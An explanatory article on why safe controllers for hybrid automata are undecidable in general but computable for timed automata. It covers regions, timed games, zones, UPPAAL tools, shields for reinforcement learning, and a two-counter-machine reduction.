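# Why safe controllers for hybrid automata cannot be computed exactly, and how finite partitions still constrain learned controllers

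## Automata with clocks, automata with differential equations, and safe strategies

A hybrid automaton is a mathematical model of a system that switches between finitely many modes while physical quantities change continuously. In a room with a thermostat, the standard small example, the heater is either on or off, and the temperature follows a different differential equation in each mode. Larger examples include fuel injection, voltage converters, oil pumps and cruise control. Each of these systems needs a controller, meaning a rule that decides when to switch, and often the controller must never let the system reach a bad state, such as a crash or an overflow. Ideally, an algorithm would take the model and either return a controller that always keeps the system out of bad states or correctly report that none exists. Computer scientists have such an algorithm for models whose only continuous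 quantities are clocks, but they have proved that there is none for hybrid automata in general.

Computing safe strategies has a new use in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a controller by trial and error. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues observe in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) that learned controllers come close to the best average performance but have no worst-case guarantee. A safe strategy computed beforehand can provide that guarantee, if one can be computed.

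### Timed automata

Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, added clocks to an ordinary finite-state machine. The machine has a finite set of locations and a finite set of directed edges between them. A clock is a real-valued variable that starts at zero and grows at rate one. An edge can reset any of the clocks to zero, so different clocks can measure the time since different events. An edge may also have a guard, a condition on the clocks that must hold when the machine takes the edge.

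In *Timed Automata*, Bengtsson and Yi use the example of a lamp with one button. Its automaton has three locations (off, dim and bright) and one clock, x. Each row below is an edge that the automaton takes when somebody presses the button.

| From | Guard | Reset | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | none | x := 0 | dim |
| dim | x ≤ 10 | none | bright |
| dim | x > 10 | none | off |
| bright | none | none | off |

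Suppose the first press comes at second 3. The lamp switches to dim and x resets to zero. If the second press comes at second 8, x is 5 and the lamp turns bright. If it comes at second 20, x is 17 and the lamp turns off.

A guard permits a move but does not force it, so an automaton with only guards may stay in a location forever. Alur and Dill dealt with this by counting only infinite runs that keep returning to certain marked locations. The later version of the model, which most tools use, instead gives locations invariants, which are conditions that must hold for as long as the automaton stays there. To make the lamp switch itself off, a designer could give bright the invariant x ≤ 60 and add an edge from bright to off with the guard x = 60. The clock x cannot pass 60 while the lamp is in bright, so the lamp has to leave that location by then.

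The state of a timed automaton is its location together with the values of all its clocks. It changes when time passes, which increases every clock by the same amount, or when the automaton takes an edge. Since clock values are real numbers, even the lamp has infinitely many states, and no program can check them one at a time. Alur and Dill solved this by sorting the clock values into finitely many classes that behave alike. Their guards compare a clock only with a constant. This restriction matters because, as they show, no algorithm can answer basic questions about automata whose guards add clock values.

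### Hybrid automata

A hybrid automaton has locations, edges, guards and invariants, like a timed automaton, but its variables need not grow at rate one. In *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, Henzinger gives each location a flow condition, usually a differential equation, that constrains the variables' rates of change while the automaton is there. Each edge has a jump condition, which combines the guard with a rule for the new values of the variables. An edge can therefore reverse a velocity, for example, as well as reset a variable to zero.

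Henzinger's thermostat has one variable, the temperature x, which starts at 20 degrees with the heater off. In the location Off the flow is x′ = −0.1x, and in On it is x′ = 5 − 0.1x. The heater may come on once x is below 19, and the invariant x ≥ 18 forces it on by the time x reaches 18. While the heater is off, x = 20e^(−0.1t), so the temperature passes 19 after about 0.51 time units and reaches 18 after about 1.05. The heater can come on at any moment between those two. These models commonly leave such choices open to represent what the designer does not know or does not control.

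In this framework a clock is a variable with rate one in every location, and a timed automaton is a hybrid automaton in which every variable is a clock. A stopwatch is a variable whose rate is one in some locations and zero in others. It measures accumulated time, such as the total minutes a pump has run.

### A ball that must not come to rest

Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball*, introduced a small hybrid system that later work on safe learning has kept using. A piston above a bouncing ball can strike it, each strike costs something, and the player has to keep the ball alive. In the version of Brorholt and colleagues the ball has a height p, in metres, and a velocity v, in metres per second, with upward velocities positive. In the air it obeys

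p′ = v,  v′ = −9.81.

The ball starts at rest at a random height between 7 and 10 metres. When it hits the ground, its velocity changes from v to −βv, where β is a random number between 0.85 and 0.97, so it loses between 3 and 15 per cent of its speed on each bounce.

Every 0.1 seconds, an interval called the control period and measured by a clock, the player chooses whether to hit the ball. A hit has an effect only if the ball is at 4 metres or higher. If the ball is rising at speed v, the hit sends it down at a speed between 0.9v + 4 and v + 4. If it is falling at less than 4 metres per second, the hit increases its downward speed to 4 metres per second. The ball counts as dead when it is within a centimetre of the ground and moving at no more than 1 metre per second. In *UPPAAL COSHY*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) model the same ball as an automaton with two locations,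 InAir and Stop, and the player as a second automaton. The safety requirement is then that the ball's automaton never enters Stop.

Meeting this requirement takes foresight. A ball that drops from height h and keeps a share β of its speed when it bounces rises again to β²h. In the worst case, β = 0.85, that is 72 per cent of the old height. Left alone, a ball from 7 metres may therefore peak at 5.06 metres after one bounce and at 3.65 metres after two. It will then never rise high enough to be hit again, so failure is certain even though the ball will keep bouncing for a while.

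The point of no return is higher than 4 metres. If a ball peaks at exactly 4 metres and the player hits it there, the hit gives it a downward speed of 4 metres per second, equivalent to about 0.82 metres of extra height. If the next bounce takes the full 15 per cent of its speed, the ball rises to only 0.72 × 4.82, or about 3.5 metres, and is lost. A safe player therefore has to act earlier, while the ball still peaks above 4 metres.

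### Safety as a game

A safety property is a set φ of acceptable states. A run is an alternating sequence of states and actions, s₀a₀s₁a₁…, and it is safe if every state in it belongs to φ. For the ball, φ contains every state except those in Stop. A ball at rest stays at rest, so checking the state only when the player has a decision to make still catches every violation.

The controller chooses only whether to hit the ball, and the environment determines the value of β and the exact effect of the hit. In a safety game, the controller tries to keep the run inside φ for ever, while an opponent who controls the environment tries to force it out. The opponent may choose any possible outcome, however improbable, so a strategy that loses the ball once in a million runs is not safe.

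Solving the game means finding the states from which the controller can keep the system in φ. Write Post(s, a) for the set of all states in which the system might be at the next decision if the controller takes action a in state s. The winning set W is the largest subset of φ in which every state s has at least one action a such that Post(s, a) lies entirely inside W. A ball on its way up to a peak of 3.65 metres is in φ but outside W. For a system with finitely many states, a program can compute W by starting from φ and repeatedly removing every state in which each action might lead outside the remaining set. For the ball, W is a region in a continuous plane, so this procedure has no finite list of states to work through.

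### Sets of allowed actions

A non-deterministic strategy σ assigns each state a set of allowed actions, whereas an ordinary controller assigns it a single action. The strategy is safe if every run that takes only allowed actions is safe. It must also allow at least one action in every state that these runs can reach, since otherwise a strategy that forbids every action would count as safe.

Among the safe strategies in a safety game, one contains all the others. It is the most permissive strategy, and in each state s of W it allows

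σ*(s) = { a : Post(s, a) ⊆ W }.

It exists because a controller can switch between safe strategies and stay safe. If one safe strategy would hit the ball now and another would wait, both choices lead only to states in W, and the controller can stay safe from any state in W. This does not hold for goals that the controller must eventually reach. Someone can get to the far side of a table by walking round it clockwise or anticlockwise, but may never arrive if they keep switching between the two.

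In the ball game, a learner that is penalized one unit per hit and has no other objective will learn never to hit, which kills the ball. In the 2023 study, Brorholt and colleagues added a penalty of 1,000 for a dead ball, but the trained strategy was still not safe. A non-deterministic strategy separates safety from optimization. It specifies the safe actions in each state, and the learner chooses among them to keep its total penalty low.

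How much freedom this leaves the learner depends on the system. Brorholt and colleagues computed such a strategy for the ball and found that in most of the state space either both actions were safe or neither was. Only a small area forced the player to hit. A safe strategy that allowed fewer actions than the most permissive one would be no safer, and it might force the player to hit where not hitting is also safe.

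A safe non-deterministic strategy that restricts or corrects another controller in this way is called a shield. *UPPAAL COSHY* uses the word for any non-deterministic strategy whose runs are all safe. A shield can be built without knowing how the learner works inside. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), it depends only on the observed inputs and outputs, an abstract model of the environment and the safety requirement, so it can be simple even when the learner is complicated. The model must specify, at least approximately, which actions are unsafe in which states. The paper's argument that this requirement is unavoidable seems right, because if the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, a shield cannot identify them without some model of that environment.

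### What "undecidable" means

Whether a given automaton has a safe strategy is a yes-or-no question. A problem of this kind is decidable if some algorithm stops on every input with the correct answer, however long it takes. It is undecidable if no such algorithm exists, and faster computers or cleverer programmers cannot make it decidable.

Undecidability means that no algorithm can answer a question correctly for every input, but people routinely prove particular hybrid systems safe. A small change to a question can also change whether it is decidable. Alur and Dill showed that an algorithm can decide whether a timed automaton accepts at least one timed sequence of events, but whether it accepts all of them is undecidable.

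Semi-decidable problems lie in between. A procedure stops and answers "yes" whenever the true answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. One example is whether any run of a hybrid automaton reaches a bad location, when the automaton has no controller and is simple enough for a program to compute each step exactly. The program can examine all runs with one jump, then all runs with two, and so on. This search finds a bad run after finitely many rounds if one exists, but otherwise it may never end. While it is running, an observer cannot tell whether the system is safe or can fail after more jumps than the program has checked.

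So when this question is undecidable, no procedure can confirm safety in every safe case. If one existed, a program could run it alongside the search for bad runs. One of the two would always stop, which would decide the question.

### Model checkers and the UPPAAL tools

A model checker is a program that takes a model and a property and determines whether every possible behaviour of the model has the property. If not, it can usually produce a run that shows the failure. The result applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. Instead of searching exhaustively, statistical model checking simulates many runs and estimates the probability that a run has the property, with a confidence interval. This works for systems that no exact method can handle, but it can miss a rare failure even in ten thousand runs.

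Much of the work on safe control of timed and hybrid systems uses UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata that groups at Uppsala and Aalborg universities have developed since the 1990s. Three of its extensions recur in the literature:

- Tiga solves timed games exactly and returns a winning strategy.
- Stratego learns low-cost strategies, if desired within the limits of a safe one, and evaluates them with statistical checks.
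- Coshy, a prototype from July 2025, computes approximate shields for hybrid systems by simulating them.

UPPAAL also treats timed and hybrid models differently. When its developers added "hybrid" clocks in 2014, the *Changelog* recorded that exact model checking ignores them and only the statistical engine uses them.

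## Why safe strategies can be computed exactly when all clocks run at rate one

Alur and Dill divided clock values into finitely many classes called regions. For example, if every guard compares a clock with a whole number, the automaton can take the same edges at x = 0.31 as at x = 0.32, so both values can belong to one region. A program can list the regions and solve a safety game on them as it would on any finite system.

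### Regions

Suppose that all constants in the guards are whole numbers. (If some are fractions, multiplying every constant by a common denominator only changes the unit of time.) For each clock x, let c(x) be the largest constant that any guard compares with x. Alur and Dill call two assignments of values to the clocks equivalent if they meet three conditions:

1. For every clock x, the two values of x have the same integer part, or both exceed c(x).
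2. For every clock x with a value of at most c(x), the fractional part is zero in both assignments or in neither.
3. For every two clocks x and y with values of at most c(x) and c(y), the fractional parts come in the same order in both assignments.

A region is the set of all assignments equivalent to a given one. The table lists the regions, as shapes in the plane, for two clocks x and y with c(x) = 2 and c(y) = 1.

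| | x = 0 | 0 < x < 1 | x = 1 | 1 < x < 2 | x = 2 | x > 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | point | line | point | line | point | line |
| 0 < y < 1 | line | 2 triangles, diagonal | line | 2 triangles, diagonal | line | area |
| y = 1 | point | line | point | line | point | line |
| y > 1 | line | area | line | area | line | area |

That makes 28 regions, made up of 6 points, 14 lines and 8 open areas. The third condition splits each of the two unit squares into two triangles and the diagonal between them.

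Equivalent states satisfy the same guards, because the first two conditions fix how each clock compares with each constant. They also remain equivalent if the automaton resets the same clocks in both. The third condition accounts for the passage of time. For example, the automaton can take an edge with the guard x = 1 and then, without a reset, an edge with the guard y = 1 if it starts from x = 0.7 and y = 0.3, but not if it starts from x = 0.3 and y = 0.7, because y then reaches 1 before x does.

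Since all clocks run at the same rate, the state moves through the plane along a diagonal, and any two states in one region pass through the same regions in the same order. From the triangle with 1 < x < 2 and 0 < y < x − 1, for example, x always reaches 2 before y reaches 1. Only the delays differ between states in the same region, so y needs 0.3 time units to reach 1 from (0.3, 0.7) but 0.8 from the equivalent state (0.1, 0.2). The order in which the state passes through regions is enough to determine which locations the automaton can reach.

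Alur and Dill then built a finite graph, the region automaton, whose nodes are pairs of a location and a region. An edge leads from one node to another if the timed automaton can get from the first to the second by letting some time pass and then making a jump. A program can check whether the timed automaton can reach a bad location by searching this graph.

The graph can be enormous. For n clocks, the number of regions is at most

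n! · 2ⁿ · (product of 2c(x) + 2 over all clocks x).

For the two clocks in the table, this bound is 192, while the true number is 28. For ten clocks with constants up to 10, the bound is about 10²³. A program can save memory by guessing a path one region at a time and storing only the current region. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

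Alur and Dill also proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is in the class PSPACE and at least as hard as every other problem there. They showed that an automaton with 2n + 1 clocks can simulate any computer whose memory is a tape of n cells. The problem is just as hard when clocks take only whole-number values, so the difficulty doesn't come from real-valued time.

### Games in which either side can act first

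In the ball game, the player makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. In a timed game, the controller and the environment each choose when to act. *On the Synthesis of Discrete Controllers for Timed Systems* (Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis, 1995) illustrates the difference with a pursuit. A runner needs 5 seconds to reach a junction, 4 more to reach either of two bridges, and 2 more to finish. An opponent has to block one of the bridges by second 8. If the runner picks a side at second 5, the opponent can block that bridge. The runner does better to wait at the junction until second 8, when one bridge is certain to be blocked, and then take the other. This guarantees that she finishes by second 14.

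Waiting is therefore a move like any other, and it carries a risk because the environment can act in the meantime. Asarin, Maler and colleagues (1998), in *Controller Synthesis for Timed Automata*, give a definition that takes this into account. For a set A of states, the controllable predecessors π(A) are the states from which the controller can do one of two things:

- wait for some time d ≥ 0 and then take an action that leads into A
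- wait forever.

In both cases, the system must stay in A throughout the wait, and every action the environment can take during the wait or at its end must lead into A. If an invariant allows no more waiting and forces the environment to move, the wait ends there and is safe if all the environment's possible moves lead into A.

The algorithm starts from the set φ of acceptable states and computes

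W₀ = φ,  Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∩ π(Wᵢ),

until two successive sets are equal. From the states in Wᵢ, the controller can keep the system in φ for at least i steps. The final set, called the greatest fixed point, is the winning set W.

In equivalent states, both players have the same actions available in the same order as time passes, so π(A) is a union of regions whenever A is. Every round except the last removes at least one region, and there are finitely many, so the loop ends. Asarin and colleagues also prove that the actions left at the end, with waiting counted as an action, include those of every other safe strategy, so the algorithm computes the most permissive safe strategy exactly.

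### A drone with a four-hour battery

For example, suppose a drone is either Parked or Flying, and a clock x measures the hours since its last battery change. A dispatcher, who plays the environment, may launch the drone at any time. The controller can change the battery on the ground. It can also recall the drone from the air, but only while x ≤ 3, and a recalled drone lands and gets a new battery at once. The drone must never be in the air with x > 4.

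| From | Action | Player | Guard | Reset | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | change battery | controller | x ≥ 1 | x := 0 | Parked |
| Parked | launch | dispatcher | none | none | Flying |
| Flying | recall | controller | 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 | x := 0 | Parked |

The largest constant is 4, so the clock has ten regions: the points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the four intervals between them, and x > 4. With two locations, the game has 20 nodes. The iteration runs as follows.

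| Set | Parked | Flying | Nodes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₀ = φ | every x | x ≤ 4 | 19 |
| W₁ | x ≤ 4 | x ≤ 3 | 16 |
| W₂ | x ≤ 3 | x ≤ 3 | 14 |
| W₃ | x ≤ 3 | x ≤ 3 | 14 |

The first round removes states where the drone is flying with x between 3 and 4, because the controller can no longer recall it and x will pass 4. It also removes states where the drone is parked with x > 4, because the dispatcher could launch it immediately. The second round removes states where the drone is parked with x between 3 and 4. The drone is safe on the ground, but a launch would put it in a flying state that the first round removed. The third round removes nothing, so W is the set of states with x ≤ 3.

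Under the resulting most permissive strategy, the controller can only wait before hour 1. From hour 1 until just before hour 3 it may either wait or act, and at x = 3 it must act, by changing the battery of a parked drone or recalling a flying one. A learned controller could choose when to act within those two hours to minimize battery changes, for instance.

### Strategies that no real controller could follow

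A timed game needs a rule against stopping time. Without one, a controller could avoid a crash due at second 10 by acting at seconds 9, 9.5, 9.75 and so on, without ever reaching second 10. Asarin and colleagues exclude this by requiring every cycle in the automaton to reset some clock and contain an edge that requires that clock to be at least 1. The drone's automaton satisfies this condition because both of its cycles reset x and take at least an hour.

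In *Timed Parity Games*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Prabhu (2010) instead put the condition into the rules of the game. If an infinite run takes finite total time, the controller loses unless its own moves determined only finitely many of the steps. This rule also covers automata in which a player could block time.

Open guards cause a smaller problem. In a survey of control for timed and hybrid systems, Bouyer and Chevalier work through a game whose computed strategy is to wait at x = 2 and act when x > 2. A controller cannot follow this strategy literally because there is no first moment after 2. A further step in the synthesis has to choose a definite time to act, such as x = 2.5.

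The assumption of perfect timing is harder to drop. In an example by Chatterjee and colleagues, the controller stays safe only by alternating between two locations forever. Successive visits to one location may be at most one time unit apart, while successive visits to the other must be more than one unit apart, so the slack between visits shrinks in every round. An exact controller can keep using smaller and smaller amounts of the slack, but a controller whose timing may be off by some fixed amount, however small, eventually runs out. When the size of the error is known, Chatterjee and colleagues translate the problem into an ordinary timed game with exact timing, which an algorithm can solve. Without such a translation, the proof of safety covers only a controller that acts at exactly the prescribed times.

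### The cost of solving a timed game

The 1995 and 1998 papers prove that timed safety games are decidable but do not place them in a complexity class. According to Bouyer and Chevalier, the problem is EXPTIME-complete. The upper bound holds because there are at most exponentially many regions and the iteration takes time polynomial in their number. For the lower bound, Bouyer and Chevalier cite Henzinger and Kopke (1997), *Discrete-time control for rectangular hybrid automata*.

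Games are harder than reachability because the controller needs a response to everything the environment might do, so guessing a single path is not enough. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems, such as reachability in timed automata, need more than polynomial time, but no one has proved it. This has been proved for EXPTIME-complete problems, such as timed safety games, so every algorithm for these games takes more than polynomial time on some inputs.

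Chatterjee and colleagues showed that the number of regions is almost the only obstacle to solving a timed game. They translate the timed game into a finite game in which the players take turns, and any solver for finite games can solve it. The finite game's number of states grows only linearly with the size of the region graph.

### Zones and UPPAAL Tiga

Practical tools avoid listing regions. An earlier method by Wong-Toi and Hoffmann built the whole region graph before solving the game. Maler and colleagues objected that this can enlarge the system unnecessarily, and their algorithm uses inequalities to describe sets of clock values. In the drone game, the single inequality x ≤ 3 describes seven regions.

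Most tools define a zone as the set of clock values that satisfy a list of bounds on single clocks and on differences between two clocks, such as x ≤ 3 and x − y < 2. This form suits clocks because the difference between two clocks stays the same as time passes. Letting time pass from a zone, or resetting a clock in it, produces another zone. Subtracting the states in which the environment could do harm may leave a set that is not a single zone, but a program can store it as a union of zones.

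UPPAAL Tiga uses an algorithm that Cassez, David and colleagues published in 2005 in *Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games*. While the iteration described above starts from all acceptable states, including many the system could never reach, Tiga starts at the initial state and explores forward, zone by zone. When it finds that some states are won or lost, it passes this information back to the zones that lead to them. It stops as soon as it determines whether the initial state is won or lost, which can be long before it has explored the entire state space. The answer is as exact as with regions, and the worst case is still exponential.

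### Variables with other rates

Some hybrid automata can be turned into timed automata by rescaling their variables. If the water in a tank always rises at 3 centimetres per second, its level divided by 3 is a clock, x, and the guard "level ≤ 12" becomes "x ≤ 4". *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) extends this idea to initialised rectangular automata, in which a variable's rate may vary within an interval, and the interval may change between locations, provided the automaton resets the variable whenever its interval changes.

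If a variable has one fixed nonzero rate in each location, the translation divides the constants in every guard by the rate in that guard's location. When an edge resets the variable, the translation divides the new value by the rate in the location the edge enters. Suppose the tank fills at 3 centimetres per second in one location and at 2 in the next. A level of 12 centimetres corresponds to a clock value of 4 in the first location and 6 in the second. A timed automaton cannot multiply a clock by 1.5 to convert between them, but it does not have to when the edge resets the level, because the reset replaces the old value.

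After this rescaling, every variable is a stopwatch, with rate one or zero. When a stopwatch stops, the automaton resets it to one of the model's constants, and it keeps that value until it is reset and starts again. The translation makes a copy of the location for each possible constant and records the value in the copy's name. With n variables and K constants, the number of locations may grow by a factor of (K + 1)ⁿ.

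**Rates within an interval.** Suppose the water rises at an unknown rate that may vary between 1 and 3 centimetres per second. The translation replaces the level with two fixed-rate variables, one that rises at 1 and tracks the lowest possible level, and one that rises at 3 and tracks the highest. If the level starts at 10 centimetres, it is between 12 and 16 after two seconds. The automaton may then be able to take an edge with the guard "level ≥ 14", because part of this range satisfies the guard. If it takes the edge, the level must have been at least 14, so the translation raises the lower variable from 12 to 14.

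The complete translation thus turns n variables into 2n clocks and adds one more to handle strict and infinite bounds, which can change as soon as any time passes. The resulting timed automaton can reach a bad location exactly when the original can. Henzinger and colleagues show that reachability for initialised rectangular automata is PSPACE-complete, as it is for timed automata.

### Carrying strategies across the translation

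A translation that preserves reachability does not necessarily preserve strategies. In the tank example, one state of the timed automaton represents all water levels between two bounds. A controller that can measure the level might react differently at 12 and 16 centimetres, but the timed automaton does not distinguish these levels.

When each rate is a fixed number in each location, this problem does not arise. Dima, Hammami and colleagues (2024), in *Deciding the synthesis problem for hybrid games through bisimulation*, study such games, called initialised singular games, and translate them into timed games. They first rescale the variables to stopwatches, then replace the stopwatches by clocks that an edge can set to any constant, and finally obtain ordinary clocks. At each stage they prove that the old and new games are related by an alternating bisimulation. This is a relation between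 the states of two games under which the players can match each other's moves:

- related states look the same to an observer and belong to the same player
- for every move of the controller in one game, it has a move in the other that leads to related states
- the same holds for the environment.

In the rescaling stage, the matching move is the same action after the same delay, because dividing a variable by its rate changes the constants in the guards but not the time at which the variable satisfies them.

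If two games are related in this way, a winning strategy in either can be translated into a winning strategy in the other. Researchers had already adapted the region construction to prove that initialised singular games are decidable. The 2024 result adds a practical method, which is to solve the timed game with an existing tool such as Tiga and then translate the strategy back. The result applies to turn-based games, in which each location belongs to one player, who alone chooses the delay and the action. The drone game is not turn-based, because both the controller and the dispatcher can act in Parked.

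### A rate that changes without a reset

The drone's clock also runs on the ground, which is unrealistic if the battery drains only in flight. In a better model, x has rate one in Flying and rate zero in Parked. If the drone gets a new battery at every landing, x is 0 whenever the drone is parked, and the translation can record this value in the location. But if the drone may keep its old battery when it lands, it can park with x at any real number up to 3, such as 1.37, and has to take off with the same value.

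This step fails because a finite set of locations cannot record an arbitrary real number, and a clock keeps running, so it cannot hold one. Dividing the values into regions does not help. With the help of other clocks, a stopwatch can run for some duration, pause, and later run for the same duration again, which doubles its value. A guard can then separate original values below one half from those above it, even though both lie in the region 0 < x < 1.

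A program can still carry out each round of the game iteration on such a model, using linear inequalities to describe the sets. But these sets no longer come from a finite collection, so, as Maler and colleagues point out, the iteration may never converge. If the starting state is removed in some round, this proves that no safe strategy exists. Otherwise the program may keep removing smaller and smaller sets of states forever.

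## How one variable with two rates makes safety undecidable

Henzinger and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every model in which a rate can change without a reset. This is a stronger limit than a game iteration that may never end, since a better algorithm might avoid the endless iteration. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns automata in which every variable is a clock except one, which can switch between two rates without a reset. For any two different rational rates, no algorithm can decide for every such automaton whether it can reach a given location.

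The proof shows that these automata can run computer programs. An algorithm that could always tell whether an automaton reaches a location could therefore also tell whether a program ever stops, and no algorithm can do that for all programs.

### Two counters and a short program

The programs in the proof run on a two-counter machine. This is a very simple computer whose only memory, apart from its current line in the program, is two counters, C and D. Each counter holds a whole number of any size and starts at zero. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one from a counter that is not zero, or choose the next line according to whether a counter is zero. Mitra, in *Reachability analysis*, gives a program that multiplies 2 by 3:

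1. Add 1 to C.
2. Add 1 to C.
3. Add 1 to D.
4. Add 1 to D.
5. Add 1 to D.
6. Subtract 1 from C.
7. If C is not zero, go to line 3.
8. Halt.

The machine runs lines 3 to 7 twice and halts with C = 0 and D = 6.

Such a machine can carry out any computation, although very slowly. A computer's memory tape can be stored as two whole numbers, with the symbols to the left of the reading head as the digits of one and the symbols to the right as the digits of the other. Moving the head multiplies one number by the base and divides the other by it. This takes more than two counters, but a single counter can hold the values of several, since the number 2^p · 3^q · 5^r stores p, q and r. To add one to q, the machine multiplies this number by 3 by repeatedly taking one from the first counter and adding three to the second until the first is empty.

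The halting problem is the question of whether a given machine ever reaches its halting line. Suppose a program H could always answer it. Someone could then write a program P that reads the text of a program, uses H to check whether that program halts when it reads its own text, and does the opposite. When P reads its own text, it halts exactly if it does not halt, which is impossible, so H cannot exist. Mitra credits the version for two-counter machines to Marvin Minsky (1967). Researchers still use it to prove new problems undecidable, as in *Opacity problems in multi-energy timed automata* (2025).

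To transfer this result to hybrid automata, Henzinger and colleagues mechanically translate each two-counter machine M into an automaton A that can reach a particular location if and only if M halts. An algorithm for reachability would therefore solve the halting problem, because running it on A would determine whether M halts.

### Storing a counter in a clock

Call the variable with two rates z, and let its rates be k₁ and k₂, with k₁ > k₂ > 0. A clock c stores the value u of counter C as

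c = k₁ · (k₂/k₁)ᵘ.

A clock d stores counter D in the same way. With rates 2 and 1, the clock value is 2 · (1/2)ᵘ:

| Counter value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock value | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03125 |

The automaton's location records the current line of the program. The automaton has to halve the clock to add one to a counter and double it to subtract one. Testing for zero takes two edges, one with the guard c = 2 and one with the guard c ≤ 1. No counter value corresponds to a clock value between 1 and 2, so exactly one of the edges is available.

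A clock keeps running, so c cannot stay at 0.5 until the program uses it. The automaton works in rounds of fixed length W, and the encoding has to hold only at the start and end of each round. Any W larger than k₁ works, so we can use W = 4 for the rates 2 and 1. A third clock, a, starts each round at 0 and ends it at 4.

### The gadgets

The translation assembles the automaton from gadgets, small groups of locations and edges that each perform one operation.

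The wrapping gadget preserves a variable's value over a round, which lasts 4 time units. An invariant keeps the clock c at or below 4, and an edge resets c to 0 when it reaches 4. If c starts the round at x, with x between 0 and 4, it resets after 4 − x time units. It then runs for the remaining x time units and ends at x again. The same works for a variable with rate k if it resets at 4k instead of 4.

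To test whether two clocks are equal, a gadget lets them wrap only at the same time, through an edge with the guard c = 4 and d = 4. If the clocks differ, one of them reaches 4 first. That clock cannot exceed 4, and the edge is not yet available, so the run is stuck. A run can therefore complete the round only if the clocks were equal at the start.

The assignment gadget copies a value from one variable to another and multiplies it by the ratio of their rates. To copy c into z, the automaton resets z to 0 when c wraps. The round ends x time units later, when the clock c has climbed back to its old value x and z, running at rate k, has reached kx. To copy z into c, the automaton resets c when z wraps, and c ends the round at the old value of z divided by k.

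### One decrement, edge by edge

To subtract one from C, the automaton copies c into z while z runs at rate 2, which doubles the value. It then switches z to rate 1 and copies the value back into c unchanged. In the table, C starts at 1 and D at 2, so c = 1 and d = 0.5. An arrow marks a reset.

| Time | Event | a | c | d | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | first round starts, z at rate 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
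| 3 | c wraps, z resets with it | 3 | 4 → 0 | 3.5 | 6 → 0 |
| 3.5 | d wraps | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 → 0 | 1 |
| 4 | second round starts, z at rate 1 | 4 → 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 6 | z wraps, c resets with it | 2 | 3 → 0 | 2.5 | 4 → 0 |
| 7.5 | d wraps | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4 → 0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | second round ends | 4 → 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

After 8 time units c is 2, which represents zero, and d still represents 2.

The construction depends on z changing its rate at time 4 while keeping its value. If z stayed at rate 2, it would wrap at 8 instead of 4, reaching 8 at time 7, and the clock c would end at 1, where it started. If the automaton had to reset z at time 4, as an initialised automaton must, z would start the second round at 0 whatever C had been, and the stored number would be lost.

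To add one to C, the automaton uses the two rates in the opposite order. If c is 1, the first round runs z at rate 1 and leaves it at 1. In the second round, z runs at rate 2, reaches 8 after 3.5 time units and wraps. The automaton resets c at that moment, and the round ends half a time unit later with c = 0.5.

A run may also miss an edge. At time 6 in the table, for example, the automaton doesn't have to take the edge when z reaches 4, because the invariant allows z to go up to 8. But a run that misses the edge gets stuck when a reaches 4, so it cannot complete the round or reach the halting location.

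All variables start at zero. The automaton waits for two time units, until c = d = 2, and takes an edge that resets a and starts the program. Each line of the program becomes a gadget, and the edge out of one gadget leads into the next. If M halts after some number of steps, the automaton reaches the halting location after the corresponding number of rounds. If M runs forever, the automaton either follows it forever or gets stuck. The halting location is therefore reachable if and only if M halts, which proves the theorem for two positive rates.

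Henzinger and colleagues otherwise kept these automata as simple as possible. Each has a single starting state, its edges reset variables only to zero, and its guards and invariants are all closed, bounded intervals. Several earlier algorithms relied on closed intervals to replace real-valued delays with whole-number ones. The theorem shows that this method cannot extend to all automata with one two-rate variable.

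### Stopwatches and guessing

The drone fits the stopwatch case, where the variable's rates are 1 and 0. With these rates, the formula for two positive rates would give every counter value above zero the clock value 0, so Henzinger and colleagues instead encode counter value u as clock value c = 2 · (1/2)ᵘ.

The automaton doubles a value in three rounds by running the stopwatch twice. Suppose c is 1. In the first round the automaton copies c into z, so z is 1 at time 4, and then stops z. At time 7, when c wraps, it starts z again, and z runs for one more time unit until the second round ends at time 8. By then z is 2, and the third round copies this value into c.

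Halving is harder because a stopwatch can add durations but cannot directly divide them. The automaton instead guesses half of c and checks the guess. It resets a spare clock, b, at an arbitrary moment, which gives b an arbitrary value at the end of the round. It then stores twice b in another spare clock, b′, and uses the equality gadget to test whether b′ = c. If so, b is half of c, and the automaton copies b into c. For example, when c is 1, a guess of 0.5 passes the test, but a guess of 0.6 gives b′ = 1.2, so b′ reaches 4 before c does and the run gets stuck.

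Reachability requires only one run that gets to the halting location, and the run in which every guess is right simulates the machine. Runs with a wrong guess end at the equality test, so they cannot produce a false halt. The complete construction uses five clocks and one stopwatch.

Variables that can both rise and fall, such as the water level in a tank, lead to the same result. With rates 2 and −1, the automaton doubles a value x by letting z rise from zero for x time units and then fall back to zero, which takes 2x time units. A clock started when z begins to fall shows 2x at the end. If the two rates are equal and opposite, the automaton halves a value by guessing the midpoint of a time interval. It lets z rise until the guessed midpoint and then fall, and z returns to zero exactly at the end of the interval only if the guess was right.

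### Why bounds on the variables do not help

Safety remains undecidable even when every variable is bounded, as the levels in real tanks and batteries are. In the automaton with rates 2 and 1, every clock stays between 0 and 4 and z stays between 0 and 8. The automaton encodes large counter values as small clock values, so a counter at 1,000 corresponds to about 2 × 10⁻³⁰¹. Henzinger and colleagues point out that the construction uses the density of the real numbers, not their infinite extent.

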